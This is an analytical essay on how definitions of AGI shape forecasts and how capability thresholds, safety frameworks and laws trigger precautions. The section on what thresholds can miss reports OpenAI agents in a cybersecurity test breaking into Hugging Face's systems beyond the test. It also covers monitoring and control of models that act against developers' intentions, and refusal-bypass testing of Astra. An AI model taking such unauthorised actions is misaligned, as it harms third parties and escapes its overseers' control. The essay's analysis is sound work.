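A forecast of AGI depends on what the forecaster expects machines to do, which depends partly on their view of scaling, and on which of those achievements they call AGI. Suppose a forecaster, Ana, expects machines to do digital tasks at expert level by 2029, to work reliably without supervision by 2033, and to do physical work by 2045. These same expectations put AGI in 2029 if the definition requires only skill at a computer, in 2033 if it also requires autonomy, and in 2045 under Mustafa Suleyman's definition, which includes physical labour.

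Published forecasts vary because they use different definitions, and some also depend on conditions that headlines leave out. Most give a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two events, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results.

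- High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour exists when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first event by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The instructions for the second question were to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so the later date shouldn't reflect an expectation that employers will adopt the machines slowly.

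Ana's three dates are consistent with each other, but these two are very hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, and combining those tasks is itself a task, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation.

The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It also asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought about automating the work of a priest or a diplomat may well give a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about full automation without the earlier questions.

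The gap also appears in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of 352 researchers, who put high-level machine intelligence about 45 years away and full automation 122 years away. Between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second 48. Researchers had clearly come to expect faster progress, whichever question they answered, but a 48-year shift in a single year suggests that they have little idea of the actual date. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* similarly concludes that five groups of experts had all shortened their estimates in recent years, and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

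Even the abbreviation HLMI can refer to different events. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that gave one sample of researchers a definition of "human-level machine intelligence" under which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The survey also used the older definition of "high-level machine intelligence", which requires machines to do every task. If the last tenth of tasks turned out to be very hard to automate, the two kinds of HLMI could arrive decades apart.

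### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has questions about both a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one. Each question has resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether and when the event has happened. The criteria for the weaker system appear in an early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* reproduces the criteria for the stronger one.

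| Kind of test | Weakly general system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a typed Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and language | score 90% on puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to | average at least 90% on exam questions in many subjects |
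| Technical skill | reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam from images of its pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions |

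In both questions, a single system has to pass all four tests, so the date depends on whichever test is passed last. Only the stronger question requires a robot. Under that question, a system that did every digital job perfectly would not count as "general" if it could not control a robot well enough to build the car.

Metaculus originally used the title "Artificial General Intelligence" for nearly the same tests that it now calls "weakly general". An old "AGI" forecast from the site and a new one for the "general" system are therefore about different events.

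The medians for the two questions did not always move in the same direction.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the weak date moved ten months later, while the general date moved eight months earlier. The first change seems odd, because the weak date is for the easier milestone and models improved a great deal over that period.

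A median forecast can move later without any discouraging news about the models, because time passes without the event happening. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Suppose a forecaster held exactly those beliefs and learned only that no system had qualified by 9 January. She would have to discard the first 25% and find the midpoint of the remaining 75%. Her new median would be the date by which she had originally given a 62.5% chance (25 + 37.5), halfway between the 50% and 75% marks. If she had spread her probability evenly between those two dates, her new median would be about November 2028, nearly 19 months later than before.

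The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. January 2026 passed without a ruling that any system had qualified.

The tests themselves could also cause delay. A model trained on much of the Internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which would disqualify it, and a better model with more training data is even less likely to qualify. Developers have little commercial reason to train a special model for this test, or to spend 100 hours on an Atari game from the 1980s. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the system fail. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, but only in five-minute conversations, and a Turing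 test is only one of the four requirements.

By late October 2026 the weak date had moved almost a year earlier and the general date almost two years earlier. Forecasters then gave a 25% chance that the weak date would fall before 23 September, which had already passed. Some may not have updated their forecasts, but others may have believed that an existing model would pass. A past date can be a rational forecast because the question resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the ruling comes later.

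Metaculus users also estimated that the first superintelligent AI would follow weak AGI by about 28 months. Counting from the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first "general" system. Medians from different questions don't add up exactly, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. The order could still make sense, because a machine could far exceed people at intellectual work and yet be clumsy at assembling a model car.

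### What a conditional median leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median AI expert gave 2050 as the date of AGI. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave 2047. Both dates are much later than those on Metaculus, probably partly because the definitions differ.

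The institute required a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A machine that beat the best lawyers, programmers and accountants but was only an average negotiator might therefore fail to qualify because of that one occupation. A footnote instead defines the threshold as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which requires more skill but not success in every occupation.

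The institute did not simply ask when such a system would exist. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panel would agree that AGI existed, and then for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median probability was 80%. The date of 2050 is a conditional median, which applies only to futures in which the panel agrees by 2100. To include the other futures, multiply:

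P(agreement by year t) = P(agreement before 2100) × P(agreement by year t, given agreement before 2100)

| Year | Given agreement before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Without the condition, the median moves from 2050 to about 2057, assuming the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. In that year the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which makes the unconditional probability 50% (0.8 × 62.5%). This is approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians and may not describe any one expert's views.

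A conditional median can even make a sceptic look like an enthusiast. Suppose one person gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving this century, with a median date of 2040 if it does, and another gives it a 95% chance, with a median of 2050. The second person gives AGI a 47.5% chance of arriving by 2050, while the first gives it at most 30% by any date this century. Reporting only the median dates would make the first person seem ten years more optimistic.

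Forecasting what a panel will say also differs from forecasting AI, since the panel might take years to recognise a qualifying system. A forecaster might expect 20% of a panel to call AI progress "rapid" because some people always exaggerate, and still be almost certain that progress won't be rapid. In comments on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, readers had already objected that the Forecasting Research Institute reported predictions about panellists' opinions as if they were probabilities of the events themselves. The institute accepted the criticism and revised the report.

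### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, concentrates on a narrower milestone called the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It doesn't have to be good at other work, such as law, nursing or plumbing. The milestone matters to the group because automated programming could speed up AI research.

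*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. He kept the milestone the same, so the change reflected new evidence and modelling. For example, the group switched to a newer version of measurements by METR, an organisation that tests the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

In a later update, the group described a simple way to estimate the date from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes this keeps doubling at a steady rate.

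months remaining = T × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

- U is the uplift today. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2.
- U* is the uplift that an automated coder would provide. He estimated 20.
- T is the time in months that uplift minus 1 takes to double. He estimated 5.

With those figures, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait would be about 44 months. With the original uplift but a doubling time of 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest, it would be 15 months. People who accept the formula but expect different dates must disagree about at least one of these quantities, and they can look for better measurements of today's uplift and its growth. The formula assumes a steady doubling time, while the group's full model lets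 the rate change.

The group also estimated the date from METR's measurements and from AI companies' revenue, and got similar answers. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The milestone is still hard to observe, because no company is likely to face the exact choice in the definition and outsiders would have to guess what one would do. The group also admits that nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to qualify, which is one reason the group now prefers to extrapolate uplift.

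These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, governments slowing it down. The group had not previously been clear about this. On that assumption, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Someone who agreed with him but saw a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past that date would put the overall probability at 0.75 × 60%, or 45%.

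### Telling a verbal dispute from a factual one

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that people can find out whether they are arguing only about a word by no longer using that word and seeing whether they still disagree. Here Ana tries this with two other invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Expert digital tasks | Reliable unsupervised work | Physical work | Stated "AGI date" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
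| Ana | 2029 | 2033 | 2045 | 2029 |
| Ben | 2029 | 2033 | 2045 | 2045 |
| Carla | 2027 | 2029 | 2038 | 2029 |

Ana and Ben give AGI dates 16 years apart, although they agree about everything that machines will do. Ana and Carla give the same AGI date but disagree in every other column. A survey that collected only AGI dates would therefore wrongly group Ana with Carla rather than with Ben.

With real forecasts, the procedure needs a few more steps.

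1. Replace "AGI" with a list of milestones. For each one, specify the tasks, the people to compare the machine with, the cost and the amount of supervision.
2. Have each person give a probability for every milestone by several fixed years, under the same conditions.
3. Compare the answers. If they match, any remaining argument about AGI is about the word. If they differ, check that everyone understood the milestone in the same way before concluding that they disagree about facts.
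4. For each factual disagreement, look for a result in the next year or so that the two sides expect to be different, and record their predictions.

The third step matters because the replacement words can also mean different things to different people. Ana and Carla might discover that "reliable" means one error in a hundred tasks to one of them and one in ten thousand to the other.

Forecasting separate milestones also reveals differences that a single date would hide. In comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster compared his views with those of Eli Lifland, another member of the AI Futures Project. He expected the automated coder somewhat sooner than Lifland did, but "top-expert-dominating AI" somewhat later. The latter term means AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The two might have given the same date if asked only about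 AGI.

Halstead and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel seem to disagree about facts, not only about definitions. The automated coder is much narrower than the panel's definition of AGI, so their headline dates aren't comparable. But top-expert-dominating AI is roughly as demanding as the panel's definition, and Halstead thinks it quite unlikely to arrive five or more years after the automated coder if AI also speeds up hardware research. Combined with his 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, this suggests about an even chance of top-expert-dominating AI by 2035. The panel's medians imply only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel's cost limit, the time its members might take to agree, and Halstead's assumption of the fastest feasible progress could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

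Another of the institute's questions provides the kind of early check described in the fourth step. The institute asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, an AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is some evidence that the experts underestimated the pace of progress in software, whatever they meant by AGI. It is much weaker evidence about the other occupations in the institute's definition, where a machine's work may be harder to check.

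## How definitions enter safety plans, contracts of restraint and law

A forecast of AGI can determine when a company has to act. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. The company feared a race late in AGI's development that would leave no time for safety work.

### A promise to stop competing

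The promise applies only if the other project is close to AGI, "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Success presumably means building AGI, so the date of the trigger depends on how AGI is defined. Ana, the invented forecaster, expected expert digital work in 2029, reliable unsupervised work in 2033 and physical work in 2045. If those were her median dates for a careful rival of OpenAI, and her forecast didn't change, the trigger would come about two years earlier, in 2027, 2031 or 2043. The charter's definition requires autonomy, which rules out the first date, but it doesn't specify how much physical work a system must do.

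The charter doesn't name a judge either. OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether the promise applied, using whatever it knew of a rival's confidential results, and it would have a strong interest in finding the rival too far from AGI or too careless. The promise also doesn't cover several rivals with similar chances. If OpenAI has already reached AGI, as Brockman believes, no rival can get there first and the promise has lapsed.

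The promise still has some value. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites it as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome, and employees or journalists can hold OpenAI to that. But OpenAI could keep competing in almost any situation and plausibly claim to have kept its word. A promise that outsiders could enforce would name an independent judge, the test results that count as "close", and the staff, money or chips that OpenAI would hand over.

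Altman left the promise out of the principles he published in April 2026. He wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the promise intact, so Euronews (2026) was premature in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The new wording is weaker because it states an expectation, not a commitment, though it could apply even when no rival is ahead.

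### The level DeepMind plans for

Google DeepMind uses a level of AGI to decide what to prepare for, not when to act. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for Exceptional AGI, the level in Morris and colleagues' scheme at which a system matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults. They chose this level as an illustration and don't think danger begins at any single level, because different harms depend on different abilities.

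Their plan stops short of superintelligence because of what they call the evidence dilemma. Developers can't wait for a catastrophe before taking precautions, but precautions designed with little evidence may turn out useless or counterproductive. Shah and colleagues therefore prepare for abilities they can already see arising from current methods, and defer the rest. Most of the plan concerns two dangers: people who misuse a system, and systems that knowingly act against their developer's intentions. For the second, DeepMind would try to train the system to have the right goals, and also restrict and monitor it like an untrusted employee.

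The plan leaves out a good deal:

- superintelligence, which may have abilities that need protections nobody can yet design;
- goal drift, in which a system learns new concepts while it works and ends up pursuing different goals;
- mistakes, in which a system doesn't know that its action will cause harm, because ordinary testing should make severe ones rare;
- structural risks, such as a gradual loss of human control, which arise from many people, companies and systems interacting;
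- governance, which Shah and colleagues consider at least as important as the technical work.

Deferring preparation for superintelligence is safe only if there will be time for it later. Shah and colleagues assume that AI's abilities won't jump far when computation and research effort rise gradually, but this does not settle how many months the next step will take. If superintelligence were four years of research beyond Level 4 at today's pace, and AI made that research eight times faster, it would arrive in six months. If AI made safety research only four times faster, four years of safety work would take twelve months, twice the time available. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety research too, but they admit it is hard to predict which kind of research would speed up more.

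One of Shah and colleagues' reasons for deferring work on goal drift has weakened. They argued in 2025 that models were poor at learning new things mid-task, citing the ARC-AGI tests and Merrill and Sabharwal's limit on transformers. Models have since done far better on those tests, and they can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. Shah and colleagues recommended monitoring this ability to see when goal drift became plausible, so DeepMind has good reason to look at the risk again, although none of this shows that any system's goals have drifted.

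### Thresholds for particular dangers

To guard against misuse, DeepMind tests each model for specific dangerous abilities and adds protections when it finds them, whether or not the model counts as AGI. A capability threshold is a stated level of such an ability at which set precautions apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each of three fields.

| Field | High | Critical |
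|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | helps someone with basic technical training to create a known threat | helps an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or carries out novel attacks given only a general goal |
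| AI self-improvement | helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High level. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires them during development, because the model could do great damage before any customer uses it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level, its rule is to "halt further development". An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

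Anthropic took a similar approach in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2025 version, since rewritten, had one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a higher one for models that could help state weapons programmes. For AI research, the first threshold was fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the next was dramatically accelerating progress. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter weapons protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had.

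### Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI did much the same with Astra in 2026. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September, two days before Brockman's "AGI era" remark, it placed Astra at that level. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests with experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several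 flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, although the published examples cover only browsers and one operating system, and outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgement that these amount to "many" critical systems. The tests did not cover whether Astra could keep a firm's accounts for months or produce a new scientific theory, so OpenAI could settle on the strictest precautions while the argument over AGI continued. Under a demanding definition of AGI, such as Hassabis's, the dangerous ability came before AGI.

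The classification had practical effects. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported limits on access to the most advanced abilities, and OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule to halt development. It paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August, but smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published eleven days after the first warning about Astra, still described the update as a plan. OpenAI can argue that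 its new controls were the safeguards the rule called for, and the framework gives nobody outside the company the power to decide whether that is right.

### What thresholds can miss

The most damaging incident of the summer involved models below the Critical threshold. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra took no part, and OpenAI had not classified any other model as Critical. Under the framework, High models needed safeguards against misbehaviour only when OpenAI used them widely inside the company. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every test and training run in which models could use tools. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

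Thresholds can also miss abilities that are dangerous only in combination. Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw, exploiting it, deceiving an employee and staying hidden. If evaluators raise the alarm only when a model succeeds at one of these steps 80% of the time, they could miss a model that falls just short on each step but might still sometimes complete the attack.

| Invented model | Success at each step | Alarm | Chance that the whole attack works |
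|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 85% at one step, 10% at the other three | yes | about 0.1% |
| All-rounder | 70% at all four | no | about 24% |

If the steps are independent, the model that sets off the alarm is far less dangerous than the one that doesn't. Evaluators can avoid this by testing whole attacks, as OpenAI's second condition for Critical does, but only if they think of the combination first. A more general system can combine its abilities in more ways, including some that nobody will have thought to test, which is a good reason to measure generality as well as particular dangers. Shah and colleagues add that the danger might come from several components working together, each harmless on its own and easy to copy. A developer couldn't prevent that by restricting one model.

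Autonomy makes every other ability more dangerous, but OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for it. The framework treats long-range autonomy as a subject for research. It requires a report on safeguards against misbehaviour by the model only if the model has also reached High or Critical in one of the three main fields.

Developers can also change their thresholds. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, saying that the risk did not fit its criteria for severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The critical essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* agrees that society should handle many aspects of persuasion, but objects that no society could cope with a model at the old Critical level. The objection is sound, because a company that stops measuring an ability will find it harder to notice when that ability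 becomes extreme.

Another clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. These are real limits, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That phrase could fit any level of danger, so it gives little guidance to whoever applies it.

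### Triggers in law

A law can take these decisions away from developers. OpenAI now has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its duties under Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. It covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk OpenAI had dropped, but doesn't include manipulation among the risks whose severity and probability the company currently estimates.

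Legislators also need a trigger that officials can check, and they have mostly avoided the term AGI. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 3.6 times the threshold.

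Computation is easier to estimate than intelligence, but it is a poor guide to ability when methods improve. The DeepSeek network that did well on competition mathematics after reinforcement learning uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Its initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The European Commission can partly correct for this by designating models below the threshold or by changing the threshold itself.

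Illinois's SB 315 uses the developer's revenue as a trigger. California's law combines a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with heavier duties for developers that earn more than $500 million a year. Accountants can verify revenue, and a revenue test spares universities and small firms. But revenue doesn't measure ability or danger. A laboratory with no product to sell, such as Flapping Airplanes, could escape a revenue test whatever it had built.

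On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", a term with no defined threshold. Companies are to control and monitor their models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

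IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, because "the word super is the best word of all". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the order applies where legally possible and calls for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. Earlier in the month of the order, the American government had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

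Official American usage therefore counts a spam filter as super intelligence. Outside government the word has kept its older meaning, and CBS News' October glossary, *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, still describes superintelligence as hypothetical. The loose usage does little harm in a voluntary accord, because the companies can carry out the listed controls without knowing what the word means. It would matter in a law, and the accord suggests that legislators might one day make these steps law. A law that followed the official usage might require a firm that made spam filters to have an outside auditor, while one that followed the glossary would cover no existing system. The two governments could warn each other about incidents without a shared definition, but they would need one to verify a treaty that limited "super intelligence".

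*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a check for any definition that has consequences: who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who verifies this from outside, and who may revise it. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival does badly because OpenAI wrote it, has a stake in the answer, can revise it, and has named nobody to certify or verify. The EU's computation limit does better because developers, although they report their own figures, neither set the limit nor decide who is exempt.

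### Acting too early or too late

If precautions depend on a declaration of AGI, people can make the declaration too early or wait too long for it. Which error is worse depends on what the declaration sets in motion. Precautions are worth their cost when

p > c / (rH)

- p is the probability that the harm will happen without them.
- c is what the precautions cost.
- r is the share of the harm that they would prevent.
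- H is the size of the harm.

Suppose monitoring a model costs $2 billion and would halve a $200 billion loss, about the smallest economic loss that OpenAI calls severe. Monitoring is then worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 2%. Handing over research to a rival, at a cost of $60 billion and with the same benefit, would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 60%. Monitoring can reasonably start on a suspicion, as it did with Astra, but a promise like the one in OpenAI's charter needs a much more reliable trigger.

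Acting early has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors, and it expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Shah and colleagues warn that rules can do more harm than they prevent, citing the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. A declaration of AGI followed by no visible change might also make people less willing to believe the next warning.

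Agreement that AGI exists could come too late to guard against the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's median date for its panel to agree was 2050, assuming the panel agrees this century. A government that waited for such a panel would have had no special precautions in place for Astra. For weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, it makes more sense to test for the specific ability and take precautions once developers can no longer rule it out.

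Some harms can't be traced to a single ability that can be tested. If machines gradually took over most paid work, unemployment could rise sharply without any model crossing a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks. A government preparing for this would need to track how much work machines can do and at what price. The charter's definition is a reasonable starting point, provided the government chooses the jobs and the wages in advance.
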